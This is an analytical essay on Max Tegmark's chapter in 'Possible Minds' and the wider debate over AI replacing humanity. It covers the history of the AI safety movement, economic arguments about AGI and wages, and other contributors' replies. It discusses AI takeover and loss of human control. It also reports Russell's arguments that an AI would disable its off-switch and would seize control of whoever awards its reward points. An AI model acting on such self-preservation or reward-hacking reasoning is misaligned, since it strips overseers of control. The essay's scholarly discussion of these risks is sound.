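# Max Tegmark's "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete" and the debate over AI replacing humanity

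## Before the chapter: Wiener's warning, the AI safety movement and the digital utopians, 1950–2018

"Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete" is an essay by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on what people should do before they build machines that can outthink them. It came out in February 2019 as a chapter of *Possible Minds*, an anthology edited by the literary agent John Brockman. Tegmark complains that humanity is drifting towards its own obsolescence and mostly avoids talking about it. He wants people to choose a future worth having and steer towards it. The essay followed almost seventy years of worry about machines that learn, and a newer quarrel over whether it would be so bad if such machines replaced humanity.

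Tegmark uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an entity that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond human ability at practically every cognitive task. *Life 3.0* (2017), his book on the future of AI, defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", whether those goals are good or terrible.

Goal alignment means getting an AI to understand, adopt and retain the goals people want it to have. It can fail at any of the three. In *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, an essay for American public radio, Tegmark illustrated a failure of understanding with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The car followed the instruction literally without understanding what the passenger wanted. A more intelligent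 machine might understand the goal but not adopt it, and pursue something else. Retaining goals becomes a problem once a machine can redesign itself. In the short story that opens *Life 3.0*, a team of programmers keeps its AI off the internet because nobody knows how its goals will change as it rewrites its own code.

### Wiener and the learning machine

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of automatic, self-regulating control, with a book of that name in 1948. Two years later he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers about what such machines might do to society. In a passage that became the starting point for Brockman's anthology, he wrote that a machine that can learn and make decisions based on its learning "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have, or in ways they would accept. Wiener concluded that we should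 not let a machine decide our conduct until we have examined the laws of its action and know that it will act on principles we can accept.

The designer of a thermostat decides in advance what it will do, but a learning machine's behavior also depends on its experience. Its builders can therefore know exactly how they made it and still not know how it will behave. Wiener's rule is a fair first statement of what came to be called the alignment problem decades later.

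Brockman quotes the historian George Dyson on the first edition, in which Wiener foresaw a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on machines for governing, and also attacked the FBI, financiers and the heads of great laboratories. Under pressure from his peers, Wiener published a milder edition in 1954 without the original last chapter. His vocabulary then went out of fashion. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disliked Wiener and refused to use the word "cybernetics".

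The worry persisted on the margins of the new field. In 1965 the mathematician Irving J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would design better machines, which would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to Tegmark, the people who took this seriously in the years before 2014 were mainly a handful of independent thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most AI researchers ignored them, and some who privately shared the concern kept quiet for fear of looking like technophobes.

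### The Future of Life Institute

Tegmark came to the subject from cosmology. Axios, in *Life's third act*, introduced him as a Stockholm-born cosmologist who "refuses to be limited by a conventional understanding of life". He had worried about technology advancing faster than wisdom since he learned of the nuclear arms race at fourteen. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had first thought hard about what he could do about it.

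That January a book tour took him to London. He visited DeepMind, the AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and came away feeling that its founders might succeed in their aim to "solve intelligence". Two days later he filled a gap in his schedule with a visit to the Science Museum, where he saw Stephenson's *Rocket*, a replica lunar lander, Babbage's calculating machine and an exhibit on the history of brain science. On the way out, in a tunnel full of pedestrians, he cried. He later traced the tears to a feeling that something disturbing was coming and nobody could stop it. People had learned how muscles work and built stronger ones, he thought, and now they were learning how minds work. He wondered whether we were "inevitably making ourselves obsolete". The title of his 2019 chapter answers that question by rejecting the idea that this is inevitable.

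Within weeks Tegmark had four co-founders for a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI): his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype and who, after an hour-long call, pledged up to $100,000 a year. About thirty people came to the first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014, and agreed that their first big goal was to make AI safety research respectable. They began with an op-ed that Tegmark wrote with Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *The New York Times* rejected it, but *The Huffington Post* ran it at the top of its front page.

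### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

FLI then brought leading AI researchers to a beach resort in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. The organisers banned journalists, charged nothing and picked the least alarming title they could think of. They wanted to move people, in Tegmark's phrase, "from worrying to working". When polled, the AI researchers there gave a median date of 2055 for human-level AGI, though some guessed it would take hundreds of years.

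The participants drafted an open letter, which Galef announced for FLI on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). FLI published the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In it, the signatories write that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Their one firm demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed research problems. The letter does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

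The open letter's mildness helped it attract signatures. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Hawking and Elon Musk also signed, and the total passed 8,000. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a $10 million donation for safety research on 15 January. About three hundred teams applied for a share, and thirty-seven received one. Musk had nearly stayed out, telling Tegmark a week before the conference that a safety programme might give false comfort and let reckless researchers continue while paying lip service to safety.

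The follow-up meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced the Asilomar AI Principles. FLI staff condensed many reports on AI into a draft list, revised it with the invited guests before and during the meeting, and then polled the participants. The final list kept only the 23 statements that had at least 90 per cent support, as FLI explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

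Most of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with research culture, privacy, legal responsibility and the sharing of wealth, and Tegmark's chapter later drew on three of these. The last five address topics that the 2015 letter did not. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 covers systems that improve or copy themselves, and principle 23 restricts superintelligence to serving "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity. More than a thousand AI researchers had signed by the time *Life 3.0* went to press.

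Tegmark thinks many of the principles have "real teeth", and he suggests testing this by negating them. Anyone who declares superintelligence impossible violates principle 19, and anyone who calls research on existential risk a total waste violates principle 21. These examples are fair, but both concern what a signatory may say about AI. The list is much less strict about what a signatory may build. It calls for "strict" controls on self-improving systems without specifying them, and no body checks compliance.

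The signatories also agreed less than the 90 per cent threshold suggests. Two of them gave FLI reasons for supporting principle 19 that were hard to reconcile. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted researchers to plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed that scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but said the principle bothered him because it hinted that superhuman AI was imminent and distracted from job loss and terrorism. Still, a similar gathering two years earlier could not have agreed even on the wording.

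### Three camps

In *Life 3.0* Tegmark sorts the experts by two questions: when will AGI arrive, if ever, and will it be good for humanity?

Techno-skeptics think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is so hard to build that it will not arrive for hundreds of years. Andrew Ng, who had recently been chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 per cent sure AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime, and confirmed the figure when asked by email whether he meant 99.

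Digital utopians expect AGI within perhaps twenty to a hundred years and welcome it. They see digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. They disagree with the skeptics about most things, but both groups think there is no need to worry.

Tegmark puts himself and Russell in the beneficial-AI movement, which shares the utopians' rough timetable but holds that a good outcome takes work. The movement's case for a modest research budget requires only that the risk of disaster be more than negligible, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Tegmark devised this classification himself, and it presents his own camp favorably. A researcher like Weld, who signed the principles and worried mostly about harms that were already visible, has no obvious place in it.

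### The case for digital life

Tegmark considered Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, the most influential of the digital utopians. On 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours of the morning as a crowd gathered. Page said that life should spread through the Galaxy and beyond, and that it could only do so in digital form. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. He feared that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were based on silicon rather than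 carbon.

This argument is stronger than it may sound. If a mind matters because of what it thinks and feels, it is hard to see why its material should count against it. Keeping such a mind in permanent service then looks like slavery. Parents don't usually see it as a tragedy that their children will outlive and outdo them, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had called his 1988 book on the subject *Mind Children*. If life could fill a galaxy instead of depending on one fragile planet, delay also seems to sacrifice a great deal.

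Tegmark grants most of this. In his public radio essay, he calls it unscientific "carbon chauvinism" to suppose that only biological organisms can be intelligent. In *Life 3.0*, he argues that if consciousness is the way certain information processing feels from the inside, it depends on the pattern of the processing and not on the material that carries it out. His first wish for the future is to preserve consciousness, "biological and/or artificial".

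The argument does not support "almost certain". Musk's question was whether the silicon minds we actually build will want anything worth wanting, and showing that such minds *could* matter as much as ours does not answer it. The argument also leaves open whether the machines would be conscious. Over dinner that evening, Page had told Tegmark that this question was a red herring. Tegmark agrees about danger, since a driverless car that runs you over does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, but he disagrees about value. If the machines that inherit the Galaxy experience nothing, there is nobody for whom things have gone well, and the cosmos becomes "an astronomical waste of space". In his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark raised the same doubt about colleagues who would accept AIs as humanity's "worthy descendants". He asked how anyone would know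 that the machines had really adopted our best values and were not tricking us into seeing ourselves in them.

Musk has since given a harsher version of Page's view. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, covered the opening of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he helped found. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk added that OpenAI existed because of the insult. Tegmark, who evidently liked both men, published his account two years after the party, and it does not include the remark about extinction. Musk testified almost eleven years after the party, in his own lawsuit, and may have had another conversation in mind. Neither account comes from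 Page, but Tegmark's is the safer guide to what Page argued in Napa. In that account, Page argued that the outcome would be good, which is different from saying that human extinction would not matter.

Tegmark did not insist that humans stay in charge either. In *Smarter than us*, a 2017 interview for *The Observer*, he told Anthony that machines might outsmart people and take control, and "that doesn't have to be a bad thing, necessarily". He argued that small children live happily under their more intelligent parents because the parents' goals are in line with theirs. He thought people should stop basing their self-worth on being the most intelligent beings around. He also dismissed the idea of halting the technology, saying that asking whether someone is for or against AI was as ridiculous as asking whether they are for or against fire. His disagreement with the utopians in 2017 was about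 whether alignment would happen by itself.

### The making of *Possible Minds*

The composer John Cage had handed Brockman a copy of *Cybernetics* at a dinner in the 1960s, but Brockman, who was also Tegmark's agent and had pressed him into writing *Life 3.0*, first read *The Human Use of Human Beings* in the spring of 2016. He was shocked by how well the 1950 book described the present. That September he gathered some future contributors at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut, and more dinners and discussions followed in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He called this the Deep Thinking Project, and the book's working title was *Deep Thinking*.

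Brockman asked the contributors to keep in mind Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" and the parable of the blind men and the elephant. They could choose whether to write about Wiener. Twenty-five people wrote essays, which Penguin Press published in February 2019 with the subtitle *Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*. The contributors included Tegmark's allies Russell, Tallinn and Wilczek, as well as the skeptic Brooks. None of the digital utopians whom Tegmark names in *Life 3.0* wrote for the volume.

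## The argument of the 2019 chapter, step by step

Tegmark opens *Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete* with the history of the universe. After 13.8 billion years, he writes, it has become aware of itself through conscious creatures on a small planet. Without them it would have been "a gigantic waste of space", and if consciousness disappeared for good it would become meaningless again. It could also become much more fully aware if artificial superintelligence helped life spread through the cosmos and flourish for billions of years. With that much at stake, he finds it "embarrassingly lame" that humanity is rushing to make itself obsolete without much thought.

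He then argues that superintelligence is possible. To a physicist, intelligence is a kind of information processing that elementary particles carry out as they move around, and no law of physics limits it to brains. This answers people who call superintelligence science fiction, but not those, including some of his fellow contributors, who think AGI is possible and more than a century away. Tegmark responds to them with expert opinion, saying recent breakthroughs have made both dismissals minority views among AI researchers and quoting a "recent survey".

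The survey is reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They concluded that experts gave AI a better than 50 per cent chance of reaching overall human ability by 2040–50, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. But they sent out the questions between November 2012 and May 2013, before most of the decade's breakthroughs, so the answers are not evidence that those breakthroughs changed anyone's mind. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences in Oxford on AGI, a field whose members are committed to the idea. Only 29 of the hundred most cited AI authors replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

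The mix of respondents had a limited effect on the results. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 among the AGI enthusiasts and 2050 among the most cited authors. The wording is a bigger problem, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is an easier target than Tegmark's AGI. Their medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did when asked for the year of a 90 per cent chance.

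Tegmark's argument does not depend on the dates being right, because over billions of years, he says, it makes little difference whether AGI takes thirty years or three hundred. Oddly, he does not mention that respondents, on average, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31 per cent, the result that would have helped his argument most.

### The rush and the silence

Tegmark gives three reasons why people would build something that makes them obsolete. The first is profit. Whenever a machine does a job better and more cheaply than people, its makers and users earn money and consumers get cheaper products. Displaced workers have usually found other jobs, but the incentive to replace them would remain even if they stopped finding any. The second is curiosity, which led scientists to discover how to make nuclear weapons and engineer pandemics even without a profit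 motive. The third is the desire for longer, healthier lives. Almost everyone supports technology that promises them, and some people hope to escape death altogether by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

Tegmark concludes that humanity is on a slippery slope toward what he calls "our economic obsolescence". He thinks AGI would be the biggest event in human history, and he gives three reasons why people discuss its consequences so little. One is money. He cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's quip that people rarely understand what they are paid not to understand, and says that spokesmen for companies and university groups often deny risks they privately acknowledge.

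Another is poor foresight. People evolved to fear concrete threats more than abstract ones. A nuclear explosion was still an abstract threat in 1930, when nobody could have shown the public a film of one. Even Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Tegmark adds that people avoid thinking about disturbing threats when they believe nothing can be done.

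These explanations show how people could overlook a real danger, but they are not evidence that it is real. A researcher whose salary depends on AI may still be right about it. Tegmark himself gives counterexamples to Rutherford, noting that experts have also been too optimistic, as with the fusion reactors and flying cars they promised, which have yet to arrive.

Tegmark says little about people who welcome AGI. He recalls that in 2014 some people dismissed AI risk because they expected AGI soon and thought it was virtually guaranteed to be beneficial, which is close to what Larry Page told Musk. But he doesn't name Page or any other digital utopian, and most of the chapter is about people who would rather not discuss AGI at all.

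### Choosing a destination

Tegmark's remedy begins with an attractive goal. AGI could help solve disease, climate change and poverty, and he thinks that the more detailed people's shared vision is, the harder they will work together. Tegmark (2017) had made the same point on public radio by imagining a woman who, when asked about her future, says she sees herself "perhaps in a cancer ward, or in jail". He would tell her to picture a future that excites her before discussing the pitfalls, and he thinks humanity, with its dystopian films, plans as badly as she does.

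For the steering, Tegmark picks three of the Asilomar principles. Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, the wealth AI creates should benefit everyone, and investment in AI should come with funding for research on keeping it beneficial. He describes the first two as ways to avoid bad Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if all did. An arms race could push the price of anonymous assassination towards zero, and no country could safely quit the race alone.

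In Tegmark's plan, safety researchers must solve goal alignment before AGI arrives. He argues that as long as machines are fairly stupid, human goals will win in the end, and the only uncertainty is how much trouble the machines cause first. But he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, so a superintelligence is by definition much better than people at accomplishing its goals and "will therefore prevail".

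"The real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence", Tegmark writes. People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants, but they want electricity and the ants are in the way. He advises against putting humanity in the ants' position.

People often tell Tegmark to build smarter machines and let them work out what the future should look like. He replies that this confuses intelligence with morality. Intelligence helps with good and bad goals alike, and nobody thinks a smarter Hitler would have made the world better.

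Obedience would not solve the problem either. Tegmark compares a superintelligence that perfectly served its owner to an "on steroids" version of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Such a machine would carry out its owner's goals with ruthless efficiency, whatever they were. This is one of the best points in the chapter, because it shows that engineers could solve the technical problem of alignment and still cause a catastrophe. Somebody has to decide whose goals the machine should have, and Tegmark thinks it would be irresponsible to leave that decision until after AGI.

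Tegmark answers the charge of scaremongering by pointing to NASA. Before it sent astronauts to the Moon on a 110-meter rocket full of fuel, its engineers went through everything that could go wrong, and nobody calls that scaremongering. The comparison is a fair defense of thinking about failure, but it makes the task sound more manageable than it is. NASA understood the physics and could fly its rockets without a crew first, whereas if Tegmark is right about superintelligence, a failed test might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

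### Would people still have well-paid work?

Tegmark thinks the economic part of his argument is true by definition. He reasons that if affordable AGI exists, machines can do every job more cheaply than people, so anyone who says that people will always find well-paid work is in effect predicting that AI researchers will fail. But he defines AGI only as matching humans at every *cognitive* task. That definition doesn't cover physical work such as bricklaying or the cost of running the machine, so his argument depends mostly on the assumption that AGI will be affordable.

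Economists' standard objection is comparative advantage, the principle that it makes sense to specialize in what you do best relative to your alternatives. The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. Suppose one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour and could do nothing else nearly as valuable. The AI is five times better at medicine, but if it does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If they swap, they produce $1,000 plus the little the doctor could produce as an engineer. Hiring the human therefore makes sense as long as computing power is scarce.

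In the same example, her comparative advantage protects her wage only while computing power is valuable elsewhere. A fifth of a unit can do an hour of her work. When a unit is worth $2,000 elsewhere, that fifth costs $400, so replacing her makes no sense. If computing power became so plentiful that a unit was worth only $100, replacing her would cost $20, and nobody would pay her more than that. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, but she might not be able to pay for food. Smith expects a unit to stay expensive however many there are, because a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for AI. But he concedes that people and AI both need energy, and that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy beyond what people could afford. The number of horses collapsed even though they kept their comparative advantage in pulling things.

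Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, made the pessimistic case with a textbook formula. Output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is technology, and the exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output one more worker would add, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. AGI counts as extra labor. If a is 0.6 and AGI multiplies L by ten while nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold and b is 0.4, wages recover completely. But if production also needs land, which can't be multiplied, b might be only 0.3, and wages would end up about a fifth lower than before AGI.

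Better technology could make up the difference, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years, but he expects innovation to slow down eventually. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Even the optimistic *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people can find work, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

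The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a result between the two. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, AGI makes it possible to turn computing power into any kind of work, but doing so may be too expensive for some work. People therefore keep earning wages, but never more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. As computing power grows, the economy grows too, but wages level off and labor's share of income shrinks towards zero.

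Workers as a group still end up no poorer than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. Restrepo notes that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with the machines for other scarce resources. Smith's point about energy and Barnett's about land concern the same competition. Whether people could live on their wages depends largely on whether they and the machines need the same resources, and whether anyone can produce more of those resources.

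Labor statistics cannot settle this, because they describe an economy in which machines cannot yet do every job. So far they show no collapse in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked the payrolls of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

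Young people did worse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks for people rather than help with them. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys.

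The national figures are just as ambiguous. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), but unemployment also fell because people left the labor force. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*), and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Low unemployment with a falling labor share looks more like Restrepo's model than like mass joblessness. However, *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) shows a similar measure falling from 63.9 per cent in 2000 to 52.8 per cent in mid-2026, so the decline began long before generative AI.

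Tegmark is right that people cannot count on new well-paid jobs, but wrong that anyone who expects such jobs must think AGI will fail. Smith assumes that AI will be better than people at everything, and still thinks most people could earn a good living.

### Would a superintelligence prevail?

Tegmark's other argument from a definition is weaker. Being better at accomplishing goals does not guarantee winning, because the result also depends on what each side starts with. A chess grandmaster who gives up the queen and both rooks will lose to a decent club player. The people who flood the anthill have bulldozers and concrete as well as bigger brains. An AI without money, machinery or access to the outside world might know what to do but be unable to do it. It might also face other AIs with different goals.

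Tegmark could reply that "ability to accomplish goals" already includes resources. But then a dull government with an army counts as more intelligent than a penniless genius, and an AI that people have confined doesn't count as superintelligent. This makes the claim true, but we can no longer use it to predict whether a very clever machine would escape human control.

Tegmark could make a better argument. Intelligence helps in getting money, allies and access, and people will give an AI much of all three because access makes it more useful. He partly assumes this when he writes of a superintelligence being "unleashed". The prediction is reasonable, but it depends on how people deploy the machine and what defenses they have, and neither follows from a definition.

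### Obsolescence, loss of control and extinction

In the middle of the chapter, obsolescence means that machines do every job more efficiently than humans. By the end, Tegmark warns that humanity might go extinct like the many species it has wiped out, and a few lines later he urges readers not to drift "like a rudderless ship toward our own obsolescence". The word now covers job loss, loss of control and extinction.

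People could lose every job and still own the machines, vote and live well. Barnett separates wages from welfare because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. People could also lose control to machines that treated them kindly, as Tegmark suggested to *The Observer* in 2017. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone while people still did most of the work.

Profit, curiosity and the wish for a longer life explain why people would build AGI and so put themselves out of work, but these motives alone don't mean that people will lose control of it. That would also require the machines to have the wrong goals and the means to pursue them. The remedies differ too, since sharing AI's wealth would help people without jobs but would not stop a misaligned superintelligence.

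Economic obsolescence could make loss of control more likely. Restrepo observes that the economy would currently collapse if half of all people stopped working. That gives ordinary people leverage over whoever governs them, and they might lose it once nobody needed their labor. Tegmark does not make this argument, although it would have connected the two halves of his chapter.

### A conscious and benevolent successor

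The opening premise is that consciousness gives the universe its value, and it doesn't require that consciousness to be human. Suppose a kind, conscious AI has a richer inner life than any person. It looks after the last humans, who have chosen to have few children, until they die peacefully of old age. Then it fills the galaxy with beings like itself. By Tegmark's standard, the universe would still be awake, possibly more than ever.

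None of Tegmark's examples counts against this future. The ants die because the dam builders have other goals, but this AI cares about people. Hitler and Eichmann show that intelligence and obedience can serve evil, and a universe is a waste of space only when it has nobody in it. Tegmark gives no direct argument for preferring humans to other conscious beings. He ends by celebrating that "we conscious beings" give the universe meaning and then urges humanity to become master of its own destiny, as if conscious beings and humans were the same group.

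Tegmark could have pointed out, as he did in his TED talk, that nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. That is a good reason not to hand over the galaxy yet, but it is no objection to a successor that really is conscious. He could also have said that people have a right to carry on, or that most of them want their descendants to. Many readers would agree, but he would need a premise about people's rights or wishes, and his opening about the cosmos does not supply one.

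Throughout the chapter, Tegmark objects to letting humanity drift. By his standard, a replacement that nobody chose would be a failure even if it went well. But if humanity considered the matter carefully and decided that it wanted successors, he would have to count that as steering. It would then matter a great deal who decided for humanity. Tegmark raises this question when he quotes Wiener's warning and asks "who are the 'us'?", but he doesn't answer it.

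## How other contributors to the anthology answered the same questions

Tegmark wanted machines to adopt human goals. Some other contributors to *Possible Minds* thought this was unnecessary, and others doubted it was possible. The physicist David Deutsch thought it would amount to slavery.

### Is there a danger?

Jaan Tallinn, Tegmark's co-founder at the Future of Life Institute, is more pessimistic than Tegmark. In *Dissident Messages* he repeats a warning he first heard from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that progress in AI can start a runaway process that "will likely kill everyone", whereas Tegmark writes only that it might. Tallinn argues that human brains have shaped the Earth's future more than anything else for a hundred thousand years, and that superhuman AI will end that era, probably within decades.

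Tallinn regards AI as an environmental risk. People need air at roughly room temperature and sea-level pressure, with enough oxygen, and they die within minutes if any of these goes badly wrong. Computers need none of this, so a superintelligence might cool the planet to compute efficiently, without any hostility towards the people living on it. Tallinn's argument improves on Tegmark's anthill analogy because it gives a specific reason why a machine's plans might be incompatible with human life.

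Tallinn's use of survey evidence is weaker. In one survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers called the risks of highly advanced AI an important problem, or one of the most important in the field. Tallinn compares this to 40 per cent of experts saying there is a bomb on your plane. But a researcher can think the risks are an important problem without believing that the danger is already present.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the danger is imaginary. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* he argues that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. People are clever and like to dominate their rivals only because natural selection gave them both traits. Engineers could build a clever machine that has no desire to dominate.

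He also rejects the fear that a machine would cause a disaster by taking its orders too literally, for example by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He argues that this would require brilliant designers to give the machine control without testing it, and a highly intelligent machine to misunderstand what they meant. Pinker expects societies to tame AI as they have tamed other technologies. He says that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their twentieth-century peaks because governments and engineers learned from the accidents.

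Like Pinker, Tegmark holds that intelligence is morally neutral and that the risk is competence rather than malice. Pinker infers from this that a smart machine need not want power, while Tegmark infers that it need not care about people. Both inferences are sound, so the dispute is about whether a machine with a harmless goal would end up seeking power anyway.

Stuart Russell, the textbook author, argues in *The Purpose Put into the Machine* that an AI would at least resist people who tried to turn it off. He takes the argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A machine built to make paper clips can't make any more once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. The same is true of almost any fixed objective, and the machine needs no survival instinct, so Pinker's point about natural selection doesn't settle the matter.

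Russell also replies to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had written that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that nobody can tell from looking at a chessboard that the goal is checkmate, because the same pieces can be used to play suicide chess. A machine might likewise know that people object to a flood and still have no reason to prevent it.

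In a 2020 conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, Pinker said that he and Russell probably agreed that intelligence doesn't by definition imply particular goals. But he thought it was a short step from reasoning to morality, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you", so anyone who has to persuade others can't insist that only their own interests count. This might restrain a machine that depended on people's goodwill, but not one that could get what it wanted without persuading anybody.

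Pinker's best remaining argument is that an AI that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people gave it control of factories and infrastructure. The philosopher David Chalmers explained why people might do so at a public debate with Daniel Dennett in Brooklyn in March 2019, recorded in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). He pointed to Tesla's navigation software, which at first only suggested a route for the driver to follow. Tesla later added a button that let the car follow the route itself. Chalmers expected armies and stock traders to hand over control in the same way, because people would be too slow to compete.

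Chalmers was answering Dennett, who wanted people to make "tools, not colleagues". In *What Can We Do?*, Dennett accepts that human-like AI is possible in principle but sees no reason to build it, as there are already plenty of conscious agents. He worries more that people who depend on clever tools may lose skills, just as primates that lived on fruit lost the ability to make vitamin C. He wants governments to license the operators of AI systems, and he considers humanlike touches in software false advertising. Dennett died in April 2024. Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025) reports that most of the experts at a symposium in his honor agreed that conscious AI would not be a good thing.

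Brooks is alarmed by machines that already exist. In *The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into* he complains that banks, power grids and voting systems run on software that attackers can easily subvert, and that companies profit from tracking their users. Tegmark could agree with this and still worry about AGI. Dennett's advice is harder to reconcile with Tegmark's position, because Tegmark describes the benefits of AGI but never asks whether good tools could deliver most of them.

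### Can people give machines the right goals?

Russell agrees with Tegmark that alignment is necessary and, unlike Tegmark, proposes a method. He first explains why an obvious method, giving a machine points for good behavior, fails. If the machine tries to collect as many points as it can, its best strategy is to take control of the person awarding them and force that person to continue.

Russell would instead build a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He and his colleagues formalize this as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded for satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are.

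In Russell's example, Harriet likes paper clips and staples. If she has p paper clips and s staples, her happiness is θp + (1−θ)s, where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 she cares only about paper clips, and at θ = 0 only about staples. Her actual θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Robby the robot doesn't know this and treats every value of θ as equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes either two paper clips, two staples or one of each. Robby watches and then makes either ninety paper clips, ninety staples or fifty of each.

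If Harriet makes two staples, as seems natural, and Robby infers only that θ is below 0.5, his best guess for θ is 0.25. He then estimates that ninety staples are worth 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 to her and fifty of each are worth 50, so he makes the staples. They are actually worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to her, while fifty of each would have been worth 0.49 × 50 + 0.51 × 50 = 50. Harriet should therefore make one of each, and Robby should take this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent. Fifty of each is the best outcome for her whenever θ is between about 0.44 and 0.56. She does better by teaching Robby than by making what she likes, provided she knows that he is watching.

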